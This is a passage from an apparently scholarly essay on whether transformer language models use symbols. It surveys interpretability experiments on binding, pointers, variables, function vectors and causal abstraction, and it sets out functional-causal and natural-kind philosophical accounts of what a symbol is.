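Every transformer performs these calculations, even one with random weights. The architecture therefore makes addressing possible, but whether a trained model uses it to follow anything like a symbol depends on what the model has learned to encode in its queries, keys and values.

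### Binding labels

Before a head can fetch *jam* for Joe, the model has to record that Joe and jam belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. They proposed that the model attaches a label, called a binding ID, to each name and each country, so that Alice and France share one label and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer the question, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's. Like the matching numbers on a coat and its cloakroom ticket, the labels show which items belong together without describing them.

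If a model adds these labels as vectors, a researcher should be able to swap them. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the average vector at the first country from the average vector at the second. Many different countries appeared in both positions, so their own features largely cancelled out, leaving the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should make the model place Alice in Thailand. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often LLaMA, a model with about 30 billion weights, still answered according to the original text.

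| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of labels restores the original matches, which explains the last row. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the particular directions mattered.

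Addition is enough here because the name and the country have separate positions in the text, each with its own vector. If the network added the names, countries and labels into a single vector, the sum would not show which label went with which item, just as a sum of word vectors does not show which word has which role. The transformer's separate positions therefore preserve some of the information that a tensor product needs multiplication to preserve.

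A binding label nearly meets Newell and Simon's requirement that a symbol may designate anything. The same label can mark any name or country, and to some extent it works across tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's labels with labels from a task about coloured shapes, accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the same task. With three pairs in the prompt, guessing would give 33%.

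However, the labels are less discrete than addresses. Feng and Steinhardt made new working labels by mixing existing ones, but when the labels of two pairs were too close together, the model distinguished the pairs no better than chance. They also found a question-answering task in which the model bound items differently.

### Pointers

A model can also find a bound item without matching labels. Suppose a prompt says *Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea* and asks what Tim loves. By the end of the question, before retrieving the answer itself, the model could have recorded that the answer is in the fourth clause, in the clause about Tim, or at the word *tea*.

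In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) separated these possibilities with a second prompt, *Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea*, followed by a question about what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the end of this prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, into the model's run on the first prompt. The model should then output *jam* if the vector records the second clause, *ale* if it records Ann, and *pie* if it points to the word *pie*. Prompts of this kind produced all three effects in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights.

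A simpler explanation of the third result could be that the vector already contained the answer *pie* instead of a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word absent from the first, such as *cod*. The model gave the absent word as its answer when the vector came from one layer later than before, but not when it came from the same layer. The vector from the earlier layer therefore seems to have held a pointer, which failed because the first prompt did not contain the word it pointed to. This is good evidence for a state that gives access to a distant structure without containing it, as Newell's 1990 definition requires.

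### Following a chain of variables

In a list-processing program, one address can lead to another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on a task of this kind. Each program had 16 lines that assigned a digit or another variable to a variable, followed by a line that asked for the value of one of them. A shorter program might contain these lines:

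- b = 8
- a = 3
- q = b
- c = a
- z = q

If the last line is a query for z, the model has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8, while ignoring the lines about a and c. The longest chains had four steps. After training on 450,000 programs, the model gave the right answer for more than 99.9% of programs in a separate test set.

To trace how the model did this, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain, such as the 8, and copied the resulting vectors into a run on the original program, one position and layer at a time. If a copied vector made the model answer with the new digit, that vector carried the value. In many programs, the value moved along the chain line by line in successive layers. It reached q = b around the seventh layer and z = q around the eighth, and later heads carried it to the end of the program. One head handled two different steps of the chain, which suggests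 that the model used similar representations for both.

Wu and colleagues also found separate sets of directions for digits and variable names within the 512-number vectors. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. The network had therefore learned to keep a variable's name separate from its value, although its architecture did not require this. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as addressable memory.

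The experiment did not fully explain how the model handles the longest chains. In programs with four steps, the researchers could not trace the value past the second line of the chain, even though the model almost always answered correctly.

### Variables for arbitrary items

Wu and colleagues' model trained only on variables, so its learning to handle them is less surprising. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in 13 language models trained on ordinary text. Their main task used two rules, ABA and ABB. A prompt with the ABA rule might read *cup hat cup, pen fox pen, sun map*, and the right continuation is *sun*. With the ABB rule, the examples would be *cup hat hat* and *pen fox fox*, and the right continuation would be *map*. The actual prompts used random tokens, such as "iac" and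 "ilege", so a model could not rely on familiar associations between words. With two examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, match the third item of each example with the identical item before it. They pass on the position of that item, such as "first", and largely leave out the word itself.
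2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, collect this information from the completed examples at the end of the prompt. They predict that the next item will also be the same as the first.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use this prediction as a pointer to the first item of the unfinished example and fetch *sun*.

To test the first two stages, the researchers compared prompts with the same answer but different rules. For example, *cup hat cup, pen fox pen, sun map* and *hat cup cup, fox pen pen, map sun* both continue with *sun*, which repeats the first item in the first prompt and the second item in the second. Suppose a researcher puts a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the output carries the word *sun*, the answer should stay the same. If it carries the variable "same as the second item", the answer should change to *map*, which is not the correct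 answer to either prompt. Some early and middle heads changed the answer in this way, at the positions and in the order that the proposal predicts.

For the third stage, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two items in the unfinished example. Both prompts then have the same variable but different answers, so copying a head's output from one prompt to the other should change the answer only if that output carries the word itself. Copying the outputs of some heads in later layers had this effect. In all these tests, the researchers measured how far the copied output shifted the model's scores towards the predicted answer, so an effect doesn't mean that the answer changed every time.

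The model also depended on these heads. When the researchers removed heads of any one type, starting with the most influential, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the least influential heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

All the models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families had the three types of heads, and with ten examples they solved the task almost perfectly. The older GPT-2 models performed poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in Llama-3.1 70B for analogies between letter strings and between words. The word analogies relied partly on different heads, so the model may have several similar mechanisms for different tasks instead of one general symbol processor.

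*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports similar evidence from a smaller experiment, in which a model with only two layers learned an abstract pattern from sequences that followed it and then continued the pattern correctly.

The variables were not completely abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads contained some information about the particular words in the prompt. However, a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using these outputs was more than 98% accurate on problems with entirely different words. At least part of each output therefore represents the rule in the same way whatever the words are.

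Yang and colleagues leave open whether language models implement symbolic processes precisely or only approximate them. In an earlier version of the paper, they thought approximation more likely and suggested that it might explain content effects, in which a reasoner handles an argument better or worse depending on its subject matter, even though its logical form stays the same. Psychologists have found content effects in people too, so anyone who takes them to show that a system has no symbols would have to say the same of people.

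A more serious limit is that the variables have little to do in the ABA task. They only need to distinguish the first item from the second, and each leads to a single text token, whereas the address 10 can lead to a whole sentence or a list of lists. A pointer in a transformer might also lead to more than one token, because the vector at one position can contain information about the text before it, but the ABA task doesn't test this.

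### Vectors that start a procedure

Newell and Simon also required expressions that designate processes. The best candidates in language models are function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Suppose a prompt gives the examples *hot: cold* and *big: small* and then the word *fast*. A few attention heads carry information about the task, which is to give the opposite, and the sum of their outputs is the function vector. If a researcher adds this vector to the model's activations for a prompt that contains only *fast:*, the model tends to answer *slow*.

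Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about the kind of answer to give, such as an adjective, but that this information is not enough to reconstruct them. The vectors must therefore also contain information about how to get from the input to the answer.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that the function vector for a prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors, one from each example. Attention gives more weight to examples that make the task clear. If the task is to form plurals, for instance, *dog: dogs* is clearer than *sheep: sheep*, which could also be an example of copying. The experiments used simple tasks with a definite answer for each input, so they do not show how a model would represent a longer procedure.

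In Newell and Simon's terms, a function vector is at least a partial case of interpretation, because the network carries out a particular process when it receives the vector. The vector can trigger that process even in unfamiliar contexts, such as ordinary prose. The experiments do not show whether the network can also store the vector as data without acting on it, as a computer can with the name PRINT. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors worked mainly when researchers took them from the colon just before the model's answer, and that in Gemma 3 models they failed to trigger tasks when the prompt contained no examples.

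Symbols for procedures should also combine. Todd and colleagues could sometimes trigger a more complex task by adding function vectors together. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the method as a kind of analogy. For example, one might take the vector for "give the capital of the first country", subtract "copy the first country" and add "copy the last country", hoping to get "give the capital of the last country". This works best for tasks whose parts can be done in any order. Doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 8. But the sum of a vector for doubling and a vector for adding 1 is the same in either order, so the model would need another way to record which step comes first. A list records this through the order of its items.

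Function vectors also overlap with Yang and colleagues' variables. The heads that acted most strongly as symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two measures. In the ABA task, "same as the first item" can be either a pointer to an item or an instruction to copy it. A list-processing program would normally have separate tokens for a procedure and its input, but a transformer may use one state for both.

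### Changing stored structures

A symbol system must be able to change its expressions as well as follow them. If a story says that Ann loves pie and later says that she no longer likes it, a standard language model cannot delete the record at the word *pie*, because attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. The model can only record the change at the later position, and attention then has to give the new record more weight than the old one.

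This restriction also affects how models retrieve information. In *Tim loves tea*, the model can copy information about Tim to the position of *tea* but cannot copy information about tea back to *Tim*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this is why models rely on pointers when asked who loves tea.

The model has more freedom within a single position, where a block can modify what earlier blocks added, as long as later blocks remain to use the change. Each block adds to the running vector, so it can remove something by adding its opposite. Feng and Steinhardt replaced binding labels by this kind of addition and subtraction, although they, not the model, made the changes.

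A memory that only allows additions could still support a symbol system. Accountants often correct a ledger by adding an entry instead of erasing one, and anyone who reads all the entries gets the right balance. Past positions in a transformer also satisfy the stability requirement very well, since their vectors don't change while the text remains in the context. But outdated records remain there too, and attention may blend them with current ones.

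### Limits of context and depth

A transformer's learned ways of finding stored information may fail long before it runs out of positions to store it in. This could limit the number of expressions it can use, even though its design may seem to set no limit of its own, since a longer context provides more positions.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, with 20 clauses like *Ann loves ale*, information about position was reliable for the first and last clauses but accounted for only about 20% of a model's answers in the middle. There, it often led the model to a neighbouring clause. References to the names and foods themselves were more precise and made up for much of this. But when the researchers added thousands of tokens of filler text between the clauses, the information about names became less effective and that about position still less exact. Unlike the model, a computer can follow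 address 5,000 as accurately as address 10.

The number of blocks also limits how many steps a model can take before it has to produce a text token. If each block follows one link in a chain of variables, 12 blocks can follow at most 12 links. The distance covered could double with each block if every line looked up the line it refers to and then used the result to look further, but a fixed number of blocks would still set a limit. A list-processing program, by contrast, can repeat the same step until it reaches the end of the list.

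*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) cites experiments and mathematical arguments that use long chains of operations to expose this weakness in transformers. A language model can get around it by writing down an intermediate result and reading it in its next pass through the blocks, but some of its symbols would then be in its text.

### Narrow rules that look like procedures

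A model may also pass a symbolic task without using a general procedure. Wu and colleagues observed this while training a model to follow chains of variable assignments. At first, the model learned only to answer with a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mostly because the model had learned to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. The model learned to follow the chains only later.

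The model kept using the early rule after it learned the general method. When the answer was on the first line of a program, the trained model still often moved that digit straight to the end of the program in an early layer. The general method took over when this shortcut would have given the wrong answer. The model's accuracy of more than 99.9% therefore came from at least two procedures, one of which did not follow variables.

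A network that appears to do arithmetic could be applying many narrow rules. If it has to add 36 and 47, one group of units might favour answers that end in 3 whenever the inputs end in 6 and 7, while another might favour answers in the eighties whenever the inputs are near 35 and 45. Together they pick out 83, but neither group carries out addition, and no state in the network needs to represent the procedure. McCoy and colleagues' arithmetic results are compatible with GPT-OSS representing numbers in a similar way.

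One way to look for a general procedure would be to find a state that records the carried 1 in 36 + 47. If the model adds digit by digit, removing this state should change the answer from 83 to 73 and lower the answer by 10 in other sums that carry from the units. If the model relies on many separate rules, there may be no single state that has this effect.

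## Functional-causal accounts of symbols

A functional-causal account counts a state as a symbol if it plays the causal role that the definition describes, whatever form it takes. A brick and a rubber wedge can both be doorstops because both hold doors open. Likewise, when a network adds 36 and 47, the carried 1 could be a unit, a direction or a pattern across several positions. It only has to appear when the ones digits add up to ten or more, and to raise the tens digit by one.

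How strict a functional-causal account is depends on the role it requires symbols to play. Newell and Simon's symbols have to recur and combine as well as designate. If only designation is required, the definition is so broad that a thermostat satisfies it.

### Reading, writing and memory

Newell's formula for designation lends itself to this reading because it mentions a process, its input and what the process's behaviour depends on, but not the form of the input. In *The Knowledge Level*, a 1980 lecture also published as a journal article in 1982, Newell applied the same thinking to representation in general. He called a data structure by itself "impotent" and held that it represents something because of all the procedures that process it.

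Suppose one computer stores *dogs* as the number 14. Another stores it as 86, because it subtracts every number from 100 when writing to memory and again when reading. Programs behave identically on both computers. Newell noted that one could go further and describe only the input to the writing process and the output of the reading process, so that the data structure becomes "a mythical story we tell ourselves". On this view, it hardly matters that a transformer's vectors look nothing like words. But the view also makes it hard to ask which internal state is the symbol, because only the behaviour of the memory as a whole counts.

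In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King put memory at the centre of a symbol's functional role. They held that signals such as nerve impulses carry information from one place to another, whereas symbols carry it forward in time, in a form that later computation can use. One of their examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight home. If an ant walks 30 metres east, 15 north and 10 west, it ends up 20 metres east and 15 metres north of its nest, a direct distance of 25 metres. To find its way back, it must keep running totals of how far it has gone in each direction and add each new step to them. Gallistel and King doubted that changes in the connections between neurons could store such totals, because a changed connection alters how a network responds but does not keep a value that other computations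 can look up.

ALVINN's hidden activations fail this test because each new picture replaces them. The vectors at earlier positions in a transformer do better, since attention can use them long after the network computes them. The weights last longest, but Gallistel and King's doubt applies to them, because a running transformer normally cannot store a new value in a weight or copy one into an expression.

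### Exchanging one state for another

Researchers can test whether a state plays a particular role with a method based on causal abstraction. A simpler causal system is an abstraction of a detailed one if it correctly describes the detailed system's causes and effects. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three whole numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, each from 0 to 9. The simpler system is an algorithm that adds *a* and *b*, then adds *c* to the result. The hypothesis is that the network follows this algorithm and that the state at some location L holds *a* + *b*.

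Given 2, 3 and 4, the network outputs 9. The researcher then runs it on 6, 1 and 8, copies the state at L, and repeats the first run with this copy in place of the original state. If L holds *a* + *b*, it now holds 7, so the network should output 7 + 4 = 11, which is not the correct answer to either problem. Other hypotheses about L predict other outputs.

| What L holds | Answer after the exchange |
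|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| only *a* | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| only *b* | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| the whole sum | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 9 |

A single answer of 11 could be a coincidence, but the 1,000 possible inputs form a million pairs, and the hypothesis predicts an answer for each one. If all the predictions are correct, L contains the information about *a* and *b* that the rest of the network needs, and later computation uses it the way the algorithm uses *a* + *b*. L may still correlate with *c*, but it does not supply *c* to the rest of the network.

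A probe alone would not show this. Suppose the network also copies *a* + *b* into a unit with no outgoing connections. A probe could recover the sum perfectly from that unit, but exchanging the unit's activation would leave the answer at 9. Geiger and colleagues built a small network to make the same point.

Even if every exchange succeeds, L may hold *a* and *b* separately rather than their sum. If the researcher took the input vectors for *a* and *b* together as L, every exchange would succeed in any network that adds correctly, because replacing both inputs changes the problem. L would then hold 6 and 1, and the network would still have to add them. To check for this, the researcher could exchange smaller parts of L. If exchanging one part changes the answer to 13, that part holds *a* as a separate item.

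Geiger and colleagues also used the method on networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like *every*, *no* and *not* in complicated ways. On a difficult test, a network based on BERT was right 88.5% of the time and an older kind of network 46.3%. They compared both networks with an algorithm that matches the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. The exchanges showed part of this algorithm's structure in the BERT-based network but not in the older one.

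Individual units are often the wrong states to exchange. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One algorithm for this decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Researchers found no group of units that held the result for one pair, but after rotating the axes used to describe a layer's vectors, they found directions that did.

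Geiger, Harding and Icard define when a network implements an algorithm. The researcher maps the network to the algorithm by redescribing the network's states in terms of new variables, without losing information, and then grouping these variables to match those of the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if interventions on the groups have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The definition does not specify which mappings to allow.

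### Rocks, walls and untrained networks

A flexible enough mapping can match almost any system to almost any algorithm. Philosophers raised this objection long before anyone applied it to trained networks. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that passes through a series of states. Suppose a rock warming in the sun has a different temperature at noon, 12:01 and 12:02. Someone could label the first temperature "the inputs are 2, 3 and 4", the second "*a* + *b* is 5" and the third "the answer is 9". Under these labels, the rock has added three numbers. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the same structure as the program.

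If such labels were enough, everything would play every role, and the claim that an activation plays the role of a symbol would be trivially true.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation also depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. An adding machine would have answered 15 if given 6, 1 and 8, but the labels on the rock do not cover this case. Chalmers also required the physical system to have separate parts for the separate parts of the computation, such as one for *a* + *b* and one for *c*, with the right causal relations between them. The exchange in the addition example tests for this structure by combining a stored 7 with a *c* of 4, which did not occur together in either run.

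Requiring the right causal structure does not remove the problem if mappings can be as complicated as anyone likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect mapping then exists between any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
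- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit into it in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Suppose the network in the example adds *b* and *c* first. Because each input produces a different state, a complicated mapping can act as a table listing the input and the value of *a* + *b* for every state. When a researcher changes that value from 5 to 7, the mapping must supply a new state for the network, and the table can list one that leads to the answer 11. Every prediction is then correct, although the network never adds *a* and *b* separately.

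Sutter and colleagues found such matches in practice, including in networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as *Ann and Joe found a mango, and Joe gave it to* with *Ann*. The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to select the answer. When the researchers used another neural network as the mapping, they matched the algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. One model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complicated mapping matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. With linear mappings, the match improved roughly as the model's performance did.

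### Which mappings to allow

Most researchers allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. This restriction has some basis in how networks work. Each layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can pick out in a single step a quantity that lies along a direction. A mapping with eight layers of its own may find a quantity that the network's later layers could not.

However, a network may also use information it stores non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store each symbol's identity and the vector's order of magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Banning all non-linear mappings would miss such states. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a mapping in exchange for a better match.

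Even linear mappings can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that answers more than 99% of two-digit addition problems correctly. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the units, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If a state records the carry, replacing that state in the first problem with its counterpart from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotating the axes did not reveal such a state, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping seemed to.

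The apparent carry was probably an artefact of the mapping. A simplified case with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is 1 if there is a carry and −1 if there is not, but later layers don't use it. The second is normally 0, but the answer drops by ten if it falls below −1 and increases by ten if it rises above 1. The two numbers are (1, 0) for 27 + 64 and (−1, 0) for 18 + 11.

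Suppose a mapping treats the total of the two numbers as the carry and keeps the first number fixed. To change the total from 1 to −1, the second number has to become −2, and the answer drops to 81. The exchange works exactly as predicted, even though the network does not use the first number and the second is normally 0, because the mapping has connected two directions that are separate in the network.

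Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether Llama needed the two dimensions their mapping had found. Removing them lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence against a real carry, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no ordinary method of addition would do. They conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a state to play its role.

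Another possible restriction is that a mapping must work in new cases. In the task with the mango, Sutter and colleagues found that their complicated mapping failed on names absent from its training data, apparently because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find their order. The restriction is at least partly principled, because the definition requires a symbol to recur in different contexts. Geiger, Harding and Icard also value it because a good explanation should predict what a system will do next. If a network computes whether any two things are the same, it should do so for arrows as well as faces. But the definition does not specify how different the new cases must be, and the false carry also worked on problems outside the mapping's training data.

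The best restriction is to require that the network's own later layers use the state. This follows from Newell's formula, as long as the process belongs to the system and not to the researcher. The false carry fails this test. In practice, it can be hard to tell what a network uses. Removing a state can give a misleading result if the network compensates, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that defining when two directions in a network operate independently is difficult.

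Geiger, Harding and Icard are more permissive. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever a mapping between the two gives researchers reliable control over the network. They would use further restrictions to decide whether the algorithm explains the network well. This is a reasonable use of "implement", but it is too permissive for identifying symbols. Every network that adds three numbers and meets the theorem's assumptions would implement every order of addition, and so would contain symbols for *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *c*, however it worked. Even a perfect match would not necessarily locate these symbols, because exact agreement between a system and a simpler model does not show where the system represents each variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

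### A role played nine times in ten

Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on them as a search for approximate causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) likewise treat an algorithm's faithfulness to a network as a matter of degree, and measure it by the proportion of exchanges that give the predicted answer. When McCoy and colleagues edited role-filler pairs in GPT-OSS, about 90% of the edits had the predicted effect.

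How impressive a 90% success rate is depends on how often guessing would succeed. Guessing between two equally common answers would succeed half the time. In the addition example, the sum of three digits can be anything from 0 to 27, so a 90% success rate is very unlikely to be luck.

The pattern of failed exchanges also matters. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits for *a* and *b*, ten add up to 15 or more. If the exchanges fail only when the new state comes from one of those ten pairs, L seems to hold *a* + *b* for smaller sums, while something else handles the larger ones. If the failures are scattered at random, L may hold every sum, but the network may store or use it unreliably.

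One can always write a more complicated algorithm that includes the exceptions and so matches the network perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that, strictly speaking, the network implements this algorithm and not the simple one. But under the complicated algorithm, L never holds the wrong sum, because every apparent mistake is part of the algorithm. Anyone who says the network misrepresented *a* + *b* has to prefer the simple algorithm despite its worse fit. They might prefer it because it predicts new cases better, or because the larger system corrects departures from it as errors.

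A state can therefore play a role imperfectly, just as a clerk who sometimes makes mistakes can still add. But mistakes are especially harmful in symbol systems, which pass results from one step to the next. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, a five-step computation succeeds about 59% of the time, and a ten-step one about 35%. An ordinary computer avoids this by removing small errors as it goes. Without similar correction, a state that works 90% of the time might serve as a symbol in a short computation but be of little use in a long one.

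### Activations, features and bound pairs

The account does not automatically include or exclude any kind of activation. A single unit could be a symbol, but if the network spreads an item over many units, swapping one unit's activation does not swap the item. Swapping a whole activation vector changes everything the network has stored at that position, which is another reason to regard the vector as an expression rather than a single symbol.

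Showing that a feature, meaning a direction in activation space, represents something requires evidence about both its causes and its effects. A probe can show that a direction is active when the text mentions dogs, and steering can show that the model writes about dogs when a researcher strengthens that direction. The false carry shows why these two findings are not enough, since the network may not connect this cause to this effect in its normal operation. If the network does connect them, the direction represents dogs, but it must also combine with other directions to be a symbol.

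The case is strongest for bound pairs, because the edits to GPT-OSS usually worked. A false match is also less likely here than in the search for a carry. McCoy and colleagues fitted their vectors to reproduce the model's own activations, not to produce the answers the edits should give. The mapping in the carry experiment was trained on the desired answers, so its training would favour any direction that turned 91 into 81.

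## Natural-kind accounts of symbols

A natural-kind account holds that symbols form a real category, like gold or mammals, whose members resemble one another for a common underlying reason. On this account, playing the right causal role is good evidence that a state is a symbol but doesn't make it one. An activation could therefore behave like a symbol without being one, or be a symbol even though nobody would have guessed it from its numerical values.

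### Gold, whales and jade

Natural kinds support generalisations from a few members to the rest. A chemist who learns the melting point of one piece of pure gold can expect any other pure piece to melt at the same temperature. White things are not a natural kind, because studying snow reveals very little about milk.

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that gold is whatever has the same hidden nature as the samples people call gold. Chemists eventually identified this nature as having atoms with 79 protons. A yellow metal with a different atomic structure was never gold, even if every jeweller in 1500 would have accepted it as gold. On this view, people can talk about a kind for centuries without knowing its nature, and many of their beliefs about it can be false.

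Whales have lungs and warm blood and feed their young on milk, as cows and bats do. These features go together because whales share their ancestry with other mammals. Many people once classed whales as fish because whales have fins and live in the sea. In 1818, a New York jury found that whale oil was fish oil under an inspection law, although a naturalist had testified that whales are not fish. The jury may have been right about how traders used the word "fish".

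Sometimes the samples have no single nature. People use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in chemical composition. A geologist who asks whether a third kind of green stone is "really" jade may have no further facts to discover and may just have to decide how to use the word.

Hidden natures fit chemistry better than biology, since a tiger can lack stripes and still be a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. Tigers resemble one another because they inherit genes from common ancestors and interbreed. No single property is necessary, but an animal with several of a tiger's properties probably has the rest.

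Philosophers disagree about which categories count as natural kinds. Millikan, in *Reply to Nick Shea*, holds that colours are not real kinds but that a musical genre is one, possibly because musicians learn from one another, which keeps the features of a genre together. If she is right, a kind can depend on human activity, so written symbols aren't excluded just because people invented writing.

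### The hypothesis as a claim about a kind

Newell and Simon wrote that computer science had explained what symbols are, and that this explanation was "a scientific proposition about Nature". They called their hypothesis a law of qualitative structure, meaning a short, general statement about what the systems a science studies are like. Their other examples of such laws were the cell doctrine, plate tectonics, the germ theory of disease and the doctrine that matter consists of atoms.

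The cell doctrine was originally little more than the claim that cells are the building blocks of all organisms. Biologists worked out later what cells contain. Newell and Simon mistakenly mentioned in passing that all cells have a nucleus; bacteria are cells without one. A description of a real kind can therefore be partly wrong. If symbols are a real kind, as cells are, Newell and Simon's definition of them could also be partly wrong. For example, a network state that failed their stability requirement might still be a symbol, because the requirement might hold only for the symbols they knew best.

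Plate tectonics is an example of how evidence can support such a law. According to Newell and Simon, geologists accepted the theory only after it had explained many details that were consistent with one another, such as the similar plants, animals and rock layers of West Africa and northeast South America. A theory of symbols would similarly have to explain why several features of symbols occur together.

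In 1980, Newell came closer to treating symbols as a natural kind. In the extracts on Port's course page, he calls it a hypothesis that the symbols of a physical symbol system "are in fact the same symbols" that humans have and use every day. A hypothesis can be true or false, unlike a mere definition. Port sees in such passages a commitment to an "apriori, Platonic essence". But Newell said the notion had emerged from experience with programming computers, which is more like how chemists learned what gold is.

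Other passages favour a different reading. In 1976, Newell and Simon said that they had defined a class of systems and wanted to know whether that class accounted for intelligent action. If the definition alone fixes the class, researchers can discover which machines contain symbols, but not what a symbol is. Newell and Simon probably never had to choose between the two readings, because the list-processing programs they studied met the definition under both.

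Zenon Pylyshyn proposed more explicitly, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), that cognisers, a group that includes humans and perhaps some computers, form a natural kind. He argued that they belong together because they act on the basis of representations, which they encode physically as symbols. He thought that some generalisations about behaviour appear only when it is described in terms of representations. For example, a person might leave a building after smelling smoke, hearing an alarm or reading a note. These events have little in common physically, but each leads the person to believe that there is a fire. Pylyshyn's proposal concerns whole systems, so even if a language model is a cogniser, researchers still have to find out which of its states are the symbols.

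### Whether a network state could turn out to be a symbol

The case of whales suggests an argument that some activations are symbols:

1. Symbols form a natural kind, and people already know some examples of it.
2. The members of this kind share an underlying nature.
3. Some internal states of neural networks have the same nature.
4. Those states are therefore symbols, whatever they look like.

The argument is valid, and it explains why the numerical appearance of activations is no objection. Its premises are harder to establish.

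Chemists could find out what gold is by analyzing a gold ring. The obvious samples of symbols are written words and the addresses in list-processing programs, but Newell's hypothesis also covers the symbols people think with, and nobody has isolated one of those in a brain. The first premise therefore assumes that these very different things belong to the same kind.

Clancey rejected this assumption, calling it a category error to group neural structures with written symbols. A shopper who reads *eggs* on a list perceives the word and can wonder whether it means six or twelve. Nobody inside her reads her neural activity this way. A neuroscientist may map that activity onto things in the world, but the map is then a representation for the neuroscientist. Clancey made the same point about DNA, which a biologist can treat as a code but the organism does not interpret.

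Clancey's distinction between written words and neural states is a good reason to doubt that one underlying nature explains both. Written words depend on readers and conventions, whereas a neural state has its effects through its connections. This is more than a difference in appearance or use, which would not make them different kinds, just as whales and bats are both mammals despite looking different. The distinction matters less for neural networks, since the internal states of people and networks could form a single kind that excludes written words.

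Clancey would have rejected that kind too. He thought the brain doesn't store structures and then retrieve and move them around like data, because neural structures form during each activity. A transformer also computes its activations anew for each text, but attention can retrieve them later, so his argument doesn't easily apply to transformers.

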